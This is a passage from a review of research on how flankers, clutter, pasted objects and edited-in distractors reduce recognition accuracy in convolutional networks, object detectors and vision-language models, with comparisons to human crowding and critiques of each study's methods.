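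This network could recognise a digit among flankers, and even a digit in a photograph of a scene, but only near the centre of the image. It lost this ability when Volokitin and colleagues adjusted the contrast so that all the crops counted equally. The ordinary network failed on the photographs wherever the digit was. Low resolution may have been part of the problem, because this network received the entire image shrunk to 60 pixels. At that scale, a digit 120 pixels wide becomes less than four pixels wide, with the nearest flankers right next to it.

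Volokitin and colleagues tried to reduce the loss by training networks on flanked digits, with two identical odd digits each placed 120 pixels from the target. When tested at the same spacing, the networks recognised flanked digits better than isolated ones. At 240 pixels, their accuracy on flanked digits fell below their accuracy on isolated ones, although wider spacing had made the task easier for networks trained only on isolated digits. The networks had learned one arrangement, and Volokitin and colleagues judged it infeasible to train on every possible one. Mu and Gilmer's zigzag results are similar. Training on a particular distractor removes most of the drop in accuracy for that distractor, but much less of the drop for others.

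### Crowding in people and in three networks

Human crowding occurs mainly away from the centre of gaze, for example when someone looks at a fixed point and a group of letters flashes up to one side. *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi, 2019) summarises the main findings of five decades of experiments.

Under standard conditions, flankers interfere with a target only when their distance from it is less than about half the target's distance from the centre of gaze, a rule called Bouma's law. This limit, the critical spacing, is about 5 degrees for a letter 10 degrees from the centre of gaze and about 2 degrees for a letter 4 degrees away. Interference depends little on the size of the letters but strongly on how similar they are. For example, black flankers interfere with a black letter more than white flankers do.

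Lonnqvist and colleagues checked whether networks show the same pattern. They doubted that Volokitin and colleagues had settled the question, because the earlier networks were small and the repeated central crops could have favoured whatever was in the middle. They used three established designs instead: SimpleNet, a variant of the early network AlexNet; VGG-16, with 16 layers; and DenseNet-121, with 121 layers and extra connections that skip layers.

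The networks learned to recognise eight letters and two classes of outdoor scenes. During training, each letter appeared alone on a grey background, 56 pixels to the left of the image's centre. In the test, one or two flanking letters appeared 25 to 45 pixels from the target, in steps of two pixels and at angles all around it. The letters were black or white and came in two sizes, which gave 70,400 combinations for paired flankers alone. In most experiments, the researchers also reduced image detail towards the edges to imitate the lower sharpness of human vision away from the centre of gaze.

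The three networks differed greatly in how much accuracy they lost to flankers. SimpleNet, tested on images with full detail, identified 97% of letters shown alone but at most 35% with a single flanker. Moving the flanker farther away barely helped. Extrapolating from their results, Lonnqvist and colleagues estimated that it would have to be 218 pixels away to have no effect, in an image 224 pixels wide. VGG-16 was less sensitive to flankers, although it identified only 73% of isolated letters. DenseNet-121 identified 96% of isolated letters, lost much less accuracy with one flanker, and lost almost none at the largest distances.

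With two flankers, DenseNet-121 had not fully recovered even at 45 pixels. By Bouma's law, a person would recover at about 29 pixels in this display. The networks differed from people in other ways too:

| Property | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Wider spacing | Reduces crowding strongly | Usually reduces it, but mildly |
| Larger letters | No effect on crowding | Better in some networks, worse in most |
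| Flankers of the same colour as the target | More harmful | No consistent effect |
| Flanker on the far side of the target from the centre | More harmful than one on the near side | Less harmful |
| Flankers in line with the centre | More harmful than those above or below | More harmful, but mildly |
| Wrong answers | Often the name of a flanker | Flanker named hardly more often than any other letter |

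As the last row shows, the networks gave the flanker's name only 0.0125 percentage points more often than any other single wrong letter. They would have given it much more often if they had simply classified the wrong letter. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that pooling probably mixes the features of target and flanker, as Volokitin and colleagues had proposed. The lack of a colour effect agrees with the earlier result for notMNIST letters, since in both experiments the resemblance between target and flanker mattered less for networks than it does for people.

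Some of the patterns depended on the training images. A flanker below the target lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy more than one above it (89.5% correct against 95.3%). After the researchers retrained the network with the outdoor scenes upside down, accuracy was nearly equal for the two positions, at 59.7% and 59.4%. They suspect that the upper part of the scenes had contained little useful for classification. The retrained network identified 98% of isolated letters but was far more sensitive to flankers overall.

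Retraining a network could change the results even without such a difference in the images. In one repeat of a DenseNet experiment, accuracy fell slightly as the flanker moved away from the target. A distance curve from a single trained network may therefore not hold for other networks of the same design. The comparison with people also has a weakness, because Lonnqvist and colleagues took the human results from earlier publications and did not test people on their own displays.

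### Feedback, depth and debris

All the networks in these crowding experiments are feedforward, meaning that signals pass through each layer once, from image to answer. The brain also has many recurrent connections, which carry signals between neighbouring cells or from later stages back to earlier ones. Many researchers think these connections help people separate an object from its surroundings. According to *Scene complexity modulates degree of feedback activity during object detection* (2018), brain responses that occur more than about 150 milliseconds after an image appears probably reflect such feedback.

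Much of the evidence comes from backward masking, in which a meaningless pattern follows the image almost immediately. The pattern is thought to disrupt feedback while leaving the first wave of processing intact. In *Beyond core object recognition* (2019), masking impaired people's recognition of partly hidden objects but had no significant effect on fully visible ones. AlexNet, a network without feedback, matched people on the fully visible objects but did significantly worse on the partly hidden ones. However, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) cites evidence that feedback also contributes when objects are in plain view.

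Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether feedback connections help networks too. They built small networks with two hidden layers and added sideways connections within a layer, top-down connections from the second layer to the first, or both. The recurrent networks processed each image in four steps. To control for the extra adjustable weights in the recurrent networks, they also built larger feedforward networks, including one with bigger filters.

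In their "digit debris" task, 10, 30 or 50 fragments of digits lie on top of a single printed digit. With 10 fragments, the feedforward network with bigger filters had an error rate of 1.73%, and the network with both kinds of recurrent connection had 0.80%. With 50 fragments, the rates rose to 29.58% and 9.32%. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same level of debris, as in Cluttered Translated MNIST.

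They then took the networks trained with 50 fragments and tested them on digits without any. This gives a drop for each network, although the unfamiliar images here are the clean ones:

| Network trained on heavy debris | Accuracy without debris | Accuracy with debris | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, small filters | 20.63% | 24.37% | −3.74 |
| Feedforward, bigger filters | 99.66% | 70.42% | 29.24 |
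| Top-down connections | 96.90% | 82.99% | 13.91 |
| Sideways connections | 97.89% | 88.87% | 9.02 |
| Both kinds | 99.45% | 90.68% | 8.77 |

The feedforward network with bigger filters had learned the digits almost perfectly, so the debris caused its errors on cluttered images. The network with small filters has a negative drop, meaning it was more accurate with debris than without, but only because it never learned to recognise digits properly.

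In the other task, which Spoerer and colleagues call "digit clutter", three, four or five whole digits overlap and the network must name them all. Every digit is therefore a target, and none is clutter in the sense used here. The network with both kinds of recurrent connection again made the fewest errors, but from three digits to five its error rate rose about as much as that of the feedforward network with bigger filters (9.7 points compared with 10.2). The network whose only recurrent connections were top-down did worse than that feedforward network on four and five digits.

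Feedback also helped against random noise. Spoerer and colleagues had expected no particular benefit there, because random noise has no structure to separate from the digit. In the noisiest condition, the feedforward network with bigger filters misclassified 17.44% of handwritten digits, while the network with both kinds of recurrent connection misclassified 8.85%. Since feedback improved recognition under difficult conditions in general, the debris results are weak evidence for a special mechanism that removes clutter.

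A recurrent network that runs for four steps also performs more operations in sequence than a feedforward network with two hidden layers. A feedforward network can perform more operations if it has more layers. Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, compared seven feedforward networks of 6 to 152 layers. They placed cut-out objects from 27 categories on a white background, in a scene where such objects usually occur, or in an unsuitable scene. Forty people also took part, and saw each picture for 32 milliseconds before a mask.

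People did best on white backgrounds, next best in suitable scenes and worst in unsuitable ones. The networks also did worst in unsuitable scenes, but did at least as well in suitable scenes as on white. The gap between suitable and unsuitable scenes was largest for the 6-layer network and shrank as the networks got deeper. Adding noise to an unsuitable background improved recognition, which is direct evidence that the background had been interfering. When the researchers moved a grey patch across the pictures, hiding parts of the background changed the deeper networks' output less than the shallower networks'. They concluded that deep networks learn to separate objects from backgrounds without a component designed for it.

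This experiment varied whether the background suited the object, not how complex it was. In a later study, *On the Necessity of Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, Seijdel, Loke and colleagues (2021) showed 60 people objects on backgrounds of increasing complexity. *Recurrent processing during object recognition*, a version of the same study, reports that scalp recordings carried information about the object's identity later when the background was more complex. Complex backgrounds also impaired feedforward and shallower networks more than recurrent and deeper ones, so it remains unclear whether recurrence offers anything that more layers would not.

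Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, addressed that question with 15 networks and 218 people. The networks included versions of the designs that Spoerer and colleagues used, now trained on photographs, and deeper feedforward networks built to match recurrent ones in size. The task was to sort objects into eight categories under 17 conditions. Most conditions hid or removed parts of the object, but two placed it on a lightly or heavily cluttered background. The backgrounds were photographs scrambled so that no recognisable objects remained.

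Adding recurrent connections to the small network generally raised its accuracy, but feedforward networks of similar size did about as well. Across the 15 networks, accuracy rose with the number of adjustable weights (a correlation of 0.69), and Maniquet and colleagues found no significant effect of recurrence after allowing for size. VGG16, a large feedforward network, was the most accurate. The networks ranked in broadly the same order in most conditions, and the two clear exceptions involved heavy occlusion rather than cluttered backgrounds.

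The study also compared the mistakes people and networks made, such as how often each called a cat a bird. Among the recurrent networks, larger ones made less human-like mistakes (a correlation of −0.84 between size and similarity to human errors). Among the feedforward networks, similarity to human errors did not decline with size.

These results suggest that feedback helps networks by adding computation, which extra layers can also provide. They do not support a particular advantage for feedback in clutter. The added computation could explain the earlier results with digits, because Spoerer and colleagues matched their networks approximately for the number of weights but did not test a deeper feedforward one. However, the evidence on clutter is limited, since it comes from two conditions, neither of which included competing objects. Other forms of feedback might also work better than the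 ones Maniquet and colleagues tried.

The results also do little to weaken the case for feedback in people. In the same study, masking lowered people's accuracy in the harder conditions but had no significant effect in the easier ones. Recurrence lets a brain, which cannot add layers when a scene is difficult, use the same cells again. Maniquet and colleagues note that this allows more computation without more neurons.

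More recent networks also separate objects from backgrounds without being designed to. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from a network's internal values which parts of an image belonged to an object. The classifiers still worked when the textures in the image had been replaced at random, so the networks must have represented the object's shape as well as its surface. This shows that the networks contain the information, but not that they use it to ignore distractors.

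### From simple displays to photographs

Simple displays are good for finding the cause of a failure. If a network identifies an even digit alone but fails when a letter appears beside it, the letter is responsible, because the display has no lighting, scenery or editing that could explain the failure. Simple displays are also good for measuring how the amount and distance of clutter affect recognition. Lonnqvist and colleagues could move a flanker two pixels at a time in 20 directions, which would be very laborious with an object in a photograph.

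The numbers from these displays do not apply to photographs. Most of these networks distinguished ten classes or fewer, and the researchers trained many of them from scratch on the displays. Vision-language models are trained on far more varied images. A fragment of a 7 also does not suggest a particular wrong answer the way a birdcage suggests a bird, so digit displays are of little use for studying aligned and conflicting distractors.

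Current models can still fail on letter displays. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent vision-language models on images with two overlaid texts, one formed by outlines and one by shading. At 512 pixels on a side, most of the models read the outlined text almost as well as people but almost never read all of the shaded text. At 64 pixels, neither models nor people could read the outlined text, but the shaded text was easy to read, so changing the resolution can reverse the result. Estimating how often such a model would misidentify a dog in a cluttered room requires photographs of dogs in cluttered rooms.

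## Objects pasted into photographs

In 2018, Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and ran an object detector on the result. The detector missed the elephant at several positions and labelled it "chair" at one. The elephant also affected the detection of other objects. At some positions the detector no longer found a cup or a book, and at one it changed a chair's label to "couch".

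When the detector loses the cup, that is a distractor effect, with the cup as the target and the elephant as the distractor. Missing the elephant is a different failure, because the elephant is then the target. The measurements below concern the objects in the original photograph.

### Cutting, sliding and matching

Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the test with random combinations of objects and photographs. They took these from COCO, which had also supplied the detectors' training images, but used only images set aside for testing. COCO includes a mask marking the pixels of each labelled object. The researchers used the mask to copy an object from one photograph into another, slid it across the frame and matched the detector's boxes at each position with the original ones. They skipped objects too large to move much and objects so small that only their surroundings made them recognisable.

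The five detectors scored between 21 and 43 out of 100 on mean average precision (mAP), COCO's standard accuracy measure. Even the strongest one made errors when a keyboard was pasted into a picture of hot dogs on a table. When the keyboard partly covered one hot dog, the detector labelled the visible part as a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard in another position, it labelled a hot dog "teddy bear". Rosenfeld and colleagues found such cases by ranking the pasted object's positions by how many new categories the detector reported, so the pictures show the worst errors rather than typical ones.

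To measure how common the changes were, they slid objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels. The table gives the average percentage of positions at which the original detections changed, for different overlap thresholds:

| Positions counted | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All, ignoring changes of label | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
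| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original box | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| Pasted object covers no original box | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

Much of the 20.6% at a threshold of 0.5 reflects occlusion, and people would also miss an object hidden behind another. The 4.5% in the last row is better evidence of distraction.

Occlusion may have caused more or less than the other 16.1 points. Positions where the elephant covers nothing are also farther from the other objects, so occlusion and distance change together. Some occlusion may also remain in the 4.5%, because Rosenfeld and colleagues checked only the boxes of objects that the detector had found. The elephant could still hide something useful that had no box, such as the shelf under a book.

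The threshold is ambiguous because the paper's text applies it to the match score for the whole image, while the table caption describes it as the minimum overlap for a single pair of boxes. If it applies to the whole image, a photograph with ten detected objects counts as affected at 0.5 only after losing more than half of its matched overlap, and the 4.5% leaves out many smaller losses. If it applies to each pair of boxes, one lost object may be enough for the photograph to count as affected.

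Occlusion can also affect detections away from the pasted object. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then keeps the one with the highest confidence score in each cluster and discards the rest, which is called non-maximum suppression. If the elephant hides part of a chair, the chair's box may get a lower score and be discarded, while an overlapping box labelled "couch" may be kept. That box can then suppress another one farther away. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested this as a partial explanation but did not test it.

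### A cat labelled as a zebra

Their preferred explanation was feature interference. The detectors they tested classified each object from features inside a rectangular area or at a fixed place in the image. A rectangle around a cat also contains pixels that are not part of the cat, and each feature depends on a wide area of pixels, including some outside the rectangle. Whatever is next to an object can therefore affect its label.

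As a demonstration, they took a picture in which the detector YOLOv3 had labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra, and changed everything except the cat:

- With all pixels outside the cat's box set to zero (black), the label was still "zebra".
- With the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat set to zero as well, the label became "cat".
- With random noise in the area outside the box, the label became "dog".

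The first two results show that the material beside the cat, inside its box, was enough to produce the wrong label. The third shows that pixels outside the box can also change the label, even when the cat itself is unchanged. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that such interference perhaps caused most of the errors they had seen. One picture is weak evidence for that, especially because black areas and random noise are themselves unnatural.

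Later detectors also use pixels outside the box. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) identified the pixels responsible for detections in COCO photographs. At least some of these pixels lay outside the box in 62% of images for a version of YOLO, 63% for RT-DETR and 75% for Faster R-CNN. It is unclear from these percentages whether the outside pixels helped or misled the detectors.

Evidence is mixed on how far an object affects the features around it in newer networks. Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, studied four versions of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They measured how much the features of a patch of background changed between the whole photograph and a crop. In the middle layers, the features of background 4 to 16 pixels from an object changed 32–67% more than those of background at least 64 pixels away.

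However, objects tend to be near the centre of photographs, so patches near objects are also more central. When Kumar and Jain compared patches at the same position in the image, the difference disappeared in the two standard versions of the network. In two versions with extra "register" tokens, which store information about the whole image, it shrank to 8% and 20%. It also became smaller towards the network's output. The experiment measured changes in background features, not recognition errors, so it only indirectly supports the idea that one object disturbs the recognition of another.

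### Testing detectors without labels

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, turned object pasting into an automatic software test called MetaOD. Software testers often lack a list of correct answers, which is called the oracle problem. In metamorphic testing, they instead check whether the outputs of several runs relate to each other as expected. For example, a system should recognise the same objects in a video whether it plays forwards or backwards (*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, 2026).

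MetaOD applies the same idea to a photograph i and a copy i′ with an added object o. If D(i) is the set of detections in the original, the rule is

D(i′) without the detection of o = D(i).

The rule allows small shifts of a box but counts any larger disagreement as a failure. It needs no human labels, so it works on any photograph and on commercial services whose inner workings are secret.

Detectors fail much more often when the pasted object is close to an existing one, even if the two don't overlap. In a trial with 50 photographs, Wang and Su pasted a bird either at a random place or near an existing object, without any overlap. Eight detectors produced 1,454 failures with random placement and 2,529 with nearby placement, an increase of 74%, and all eight failed more often with the nearby bird. Rosenfeld and colleagues' figures could not show whether distance matters without overlap.

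In the main test, Wang and Su used 500 COCO photographs and placed objects near existing ones. They tested detectors from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, as well as four publicly available models. Of 292,206 images, 38,345 (13.1%) broke the rule. Rates for individual detectors ranged from 10.5% to 15.6%.

The 13.1% overestimates how often a nearby object changes the output. Wang and Su first made ten insertions for every object a detector had found, 282,820 in all, of which 28,959 (10.2%) broke the rule. They then moved the pasted objects towards the centre of the scene's objects to search for more failures. This search found the other 9,386 failures, but the total of 292,206 leaves out the moves that caused no failure.

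More basically, MetaOD treats the detector's first output as the truth. Like the match score of Rosenfeld and colleagues, it counts a change against the detector even when the change removes a false detection. If the detector misses a pedestrian both before and after the object is pasted in, MetaOD counts no error. The 38,345 cases are therefore inconsistencies, some of which may be corrections. They also can't be converted into a drop in accuracy, because an image fails if the detector loses even one object out of ten. A tester could calculate that drop for COCO photographs by comparing the detector's outputs with the human labels.

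Wang and Su also used the failures for training. They trained a small detector on 900 driving photographs, then compared three ways of continuing the training. Using the same photographs alone gave an average mAP of 9.3. Adding 900 pasted images that had caused failures gave 10.5, while adding 900 pasted images that had not been checked for failures gave 8.6. The 1.2-point gain is small and was measured on only 100 photographs. These were ordinary driving scenes, so the result does not show whether the retrained detector handled pasted objects better. The pasted images also kept the labels of the original photographs, so the training treated an added car as background.

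*Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems* (2022) extended the rule to programs that write captions. After an object is inserted, the caption should name the original objects and the new one, and nothing else. Metamorphic rules are still used to test detectors. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) applies them to small local changes in images of laptops. After such a change, a detector may still find a screw but draw its box in a noticeably different place.

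### Replacing the background instead

Any rough edges are around the distractor in the elephant test, but around the target in the background replacements that Xiao and colleagues made for ImageNet-9.

Replacing the background also removes evidence about what the object is. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, with the objects cut out or covered, and these networks still labelled about 40–50% of the complete photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine classes. Pasting an elephant into a photograph leaves most of this background evidence in place.

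*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors, including recent ones such as RF-DETR and D-FINE, by replacing the backgrounds of single-object photographs with ones that contained no detectable objects. Depending on the detector, the number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors mainly found less, rather than confusing one thing with another. Similarly, when Wang and Su checked about 800 of their failures by hand, they found only missed objects and detections of things that were not there, with no wrong labels on real objects.

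### Edges, odd scenes and wrong sizes

Pasted objects can have abrupt edges and the wrong lighting or size. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) notes that their shadows, colours and perspective can also be mismatched. If these flaws cause detectors to fail, the test is weak evidence of how they handle real clutter.

Cut edges can affect detectors. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) reports that detectors trained on crudely pasted objects performed poorly. Repeating each scene with the edges blended in different ways raised their accuracy by 8 points over no blending. That result concerns training, where a network can learn to look for the edges. Rosenfeld and colleagues accepted that abrupt edges might also contribute to the errors in their test, but did not measure how much.

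Wang and Su dealt with the false edge around a pasted object by ignoring the detector's output for that object and checking only the others. This removes errors about the pasted object, but the edge could still affect detection of the objects around it. Neither study included a sham edit, such as a plain patch with the same outline, which would help to separate the effect of the edge from that of the object.

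They also argued that their images looked natural, because the pattern of edge directions in an image overlapped by 98–99% before and after pasting, compared with less than 50% for two random photographs. This is weak evidence because most of the picture stays the same, so the overlap would be high even if the added object looked absurd.

Zlotnikov and colleagues did more to rule out editing as the cause. They tried other ways of blending the object into its new background, and the pattern stayed the same. They also looked for it in unedited COCO photographs, which they sorted by how strongly each object is associated with its scene. To measure the association they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

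NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b).

Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of images that contain a and b, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. If a and b each appear in 10% of images, they would appear together in 1% by chance, which gives a score of 0. The score is 0.54 if they appear together in 5% of images and −0.33 if they appear together in only 0.1%.

The detectors' accuracy was 23–35% lower in the fifth of cases with the weakest association than in the middle fifth, and they missed 29–66% more objects. Pasting cannot explain these differences, but part of the reason may be that objects in unusual scenes are smaller or harder to see. The detectors also did somewhat worse in the fifth with the strongest association than in the middle fifth, so a familiar scene does not guarantee better detection.

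Another objection to the elephant in the living room is that no detector should have to cope with a scene it could never have met in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues answered that training images cannot include every pair of objects, and that people recognise objects out of context, though more slowly. They also copied objects to a new place within the same photograph, which added no new category to the picture. The detector still made errors. In one picture, it labelled the foot of a copied cow as a remote control when it was near a television. They gave examples from only four photographs and did not count the errors, and the copies still had cut edges and could end up in unlikely places.

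MetaOD similarly avoids odd combinations by adding an object from a category already in the photograph, choosing one whose pixels resemble those of the existing examples.

More recent evidence suggests that unusual neighbouring objects do make an object harder to recognise. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared unedited COCO photographs in which an object appeared with typical neighbours, such as a dog with a frisbee, and with atypical ones, such as a dog with a spoon. All the kinds of model they tested scored lower with atypical neighbours, by 5.4 points for a strong detector (Co-DINO) and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more training data did not help.

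The two groups contain different photographs, so the gap could partly reflect other differences between them. To reduce this problem, Gairola and colleagues also generated 5,523 artificial scenes with controlled combinations of objects, including pairs that never occur together in COCO's training images. They found gaps there too, and ran blinded studies with people to check that flaws in the generated pictures were not the cause. The results partly answer the objection, since the weakness exists outside pasted images, but they also partly support it, because an elephant in a living room tests the effect of a strange combination as well as that of an extra object. A tester interested in ordinary clutter should therefore add things that belong in the room.

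Size is harder to get right. Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted objects at their original size, which could put a huge person above a small bus. Wang and Su resized each object to the average for its category in the photograph, but an average ignores distance, so a car in the foreground may still be too small. Size strongly affects whether a detector finds an object. When Zlotnikov and colleagues shrank objects within their own photographs, accuracy on those objects fell to 81% of its original level on average, while enlarging them raised it to 105%. Moving them without resizing gave 94%. A pasted elephant of the wrong size is therefore a poor test of whether a detector can find elephants. The elephant's size affects detection of a cup beside it mainly by determining how much of the picture the elephant fills.

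### Icons and salient objects in 2026

*RECAP*, which describes a method for training models to reason about images, includes a pasted-object test for vision-language models. The test adds a small icon, chosen from a pool of 50 and unrelated to the question, to a random corner of the image where it covers nothing relevant. The questions come from HallusionBench, which tests whether models give answers that the image does not support.

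They compared three training methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small one from 2025. GRPO rewards only the final answer, VPPO gives more weight to parts of the reasoning that depend on the image, and RECAP gives more credit to steps that lead up to a renewed look at the image. Setting the accuracies with the icon against the clean ones gives these results:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Distracted accuracy | Drop in points | Relative robustness |
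|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.8% | 58.9% | 3.9 | 93.8% |
| VPPO | 64.2% | 60.0% | 4.2 | 93.5% |
| RECAP | 66.6% | 63.2% | 3.4 | 94.9% |

A drop of about four points is large for such a small icon. A 40-by-40-pixel icon would fill about 0.5% of a 640-by-480-pixel photograph. Without a control edit, such as a plain square in the same corner, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the icon's content. Strong random noise lowered accuracy more, by 9.4 points with GRPO and 8.1 with RECAP.

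RECAP's advantage on images with the icon comes mostly from its higher accuracy overall. It was already 3.8 points ahead of GRPO on clean images, and the icon widened the lead to 4.3. Conspicuous objects already in the picture still caused errors. On a question about the number of tables, for example, a prominent clock could draw the model's attention and lead to a confident wrong answer. Such cases made up about 15% of its remaining errors, or roughly 5% of all questions.

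Xiang, Rossi and Chen (2026), in *Rank-Consistent Set Reasoning for Co-Salient Object Detection*, proposed a test for models that look for the object shared by a group of photographs. The tester pastes a conspicuous object from an unrelated group into one of the photographs, then measures the loss of accuracy on the shared object and how much of the pasted object the model marks by mistake. They reported no results from this test.

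## Distractors added by image editors to test vision-language models

Some testers have an image-editing model draw a distractor instead of pasting it in, because an object such as a kennel on the lawn behind a dog needs the right light, size and perspective. This isn't necessary for an icon in the corner of a picture, like those in *RECAP*, which needs no shadow and can be any size.

Image editors also reduce the work of building large tests. For Idis, first posted in November 2025, Bae and colleagues wrote a single instruction and changed only the names of the class and the objects. Google's editing model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image then made twelve edited versions of each of the 4,050 photographs, each with one to four objects of one kind (aligned, conflicting or irrelevant).

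An image-editing model that adds distractors may also alter the target, even when instructed not to modify or obscure it. For example, it may give a dog different ears or turn a 6 in a diagram into an 8.

### Checking that the answer survives

Checkers had fewer than 1% of the Idis images remade. Distract-Bench (Sun and colleagues, June 2026), which includes diagrams, charts and tables as well as photographs, lost more than a third of its items. One altered digit can change the answer to a maths problem, whereas a slightly different lawn doesn't affect a question about a dog.

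A checker who already knows the right answer may not notice that the edit has made another answer defensible. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, a second reviewer answered every question without seeing the first reviewer's annotation, and the two settled any disagreement before the item went into the test. This check is better because it shows that a person looking at the edited picture still reaches the intended answer.

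### Accuracy by type, number and size

Bae and colleagues tested four small open reasoning models from 2025: Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, Intern-S1-mini, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and R1-OneVision-7B. All four became less accurate as the number of distractors rose from one to four. Conflicting distractors accounted for nearly all of the decline, while accuracy stayed roughly stable as the number of aligned or irrelevant distractors rose.

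Much of this comes from the wording of the question, which lists nine classes. A conflicting object is therefore evidence for one of the eight wrong answers, but an umbrella isn't.

Some conflicting objects are much weaker evidence of their class than others. GPT-5 proposed objects that often appear with each class, and people picked four of them. A birdcage strongly suggests a bird, but the list for insects includes a rubbish bag and fruit peel, and the one for primates includes a coconut. The average for conflicting distractors therefore probably understates the harm done by the most suggestive ones.

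Bae and colleagues also built a mathematics subset from problems in MathVerse and LogicVista, where irrelevant distractors did the most harm. An added object such as a birdcage doesn't support any of the answers to a maths problem, so it can cause an error only by entering the model's reasoning. Unrelated objects may draw the written reasoning away from the diagram, while related ones keep it there, but this is a guess.

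To test size, Bae and colleagues went back to pasting. They cut objects out of other pictures, scaled them to one of three sizes and laid one on each photograph. These were the accuracies:

| Model | Small distractor | Medium | Large | Loss from small to large, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 2.1 |
| Intern-S1-mini | 94.4% | 93.1% | 90.9% | 3.5 |
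| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 96.3% | 95.6% | 94.7% | 1.6 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 92.9% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 4.6 |

The losses are modest but consistent. Cut-outs of all three sizes are pasted in, so comparing them largely controls for the effect of pasting, which a comparison with clean photographs would not. However, a large cut-out is more likely than a small one to cover part of the target, which may explain some of the loss.

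### Reasoning length

Earlier work on text-only models had found that irrelevant text makes reasoning longer and less accurate. Bae and colleagues found that irrelevant objects in a picture also lower accuracy, but do not make the reasoning longer. With four distractors, reasoning length differed by less than 10%. As the number of distractors rose, two of the models wrote slightly more and two slightly less.

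The most precise figures are for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which answered each image 64 times. Its reasoning averaged 397 tokens (words or parts of words) with one distractor, 379 with two, 371 with three and 361 with four. Reasoning length varied far more between answers to the same image, with a standard deviation of 122 tokens, and it also depended more on the target's class than on the number of distractors.

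Irrelevant text in the prompt had a different effect. When Bae and colleagues added it, all four models reasoned for longer and became less accurate. When they drew text into the image, as a typographic distractor, accuracy also fell, but reasoning lengthened only slightly. Both distractors were text, so where the text appeared seems to have affected reasoning length more than the fact that it was text. This may be because extra sentences add tokens to the prompt, while an image of a given size uses the same number of tokens whatever it shows.

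Other studies compare how much added text and added images lower accuracy. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, found that added text generally lowered accuracy more than added visual material. *MoGround* (September 2026) measured how often adding a caption caused models to get a question wrong that they had answered correctly from the image alone. It also added irrelevant images to questions that models could answer from text, and this almost never changed a correct answer. But that result reflects how the items were built, so it does not show that models handle irrelevant images well.

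The clean photographs in Idis are much smaller than the edited ones, which weakens the comparison of reasoning length with and without distractors. When Bae and colleagues resized the edited images, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reasoned for longer and less accurately at low resolution. If the models received the clean photographs at their original size, low resolution would have lengthened the reasoning about them, which could hide an increase caused by the first distractor. It would also have lowered accuracy on the clean photographs, making the loss of accuracy from distractors look too small. The comparison between one and four distractors doesn't have this problem, since all those images are the same size.

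Within each condition, accuracy was also lower when the reasoning was longer, but difficult images may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. Bae and colleagues tried to control the length directly by instructing the models to use at most 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. The models then wrote much more than they had without the instruction, but their accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that length by itself does little to reduce accuracy.

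In a later version of the paper, Bae and colleagues added results for Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model that Google released in December 2025. These results partly conflict with those above. The model was less accurate at the "high" thinking setting than at the "low" one, even for answers of the same length. The high setting therefore seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, and answer length cannot fully explain the loss.

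### What the models wrote about

If the reasoning does not get longer, the distractors may change what it contains. To find out, Bae and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, go through the written reasoning and pick out every word or phrase that described something visible, such as "long tail" or "tennis ball". It assigned each one to one of the nine classes or to "other". The share that concerned distractors is

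distractor attribute ratio = phrases about distractors / all such phrases.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered correctly more than 97% of the time when the ratio was below 20%, but its accuracy was close to zero when the ratio was above 50%. In one image, an insect sits on a flower among a chew toy, a dog bowl, a tennis ball and a kennel. The model described the items as "all dog-related" and answered "Dog".

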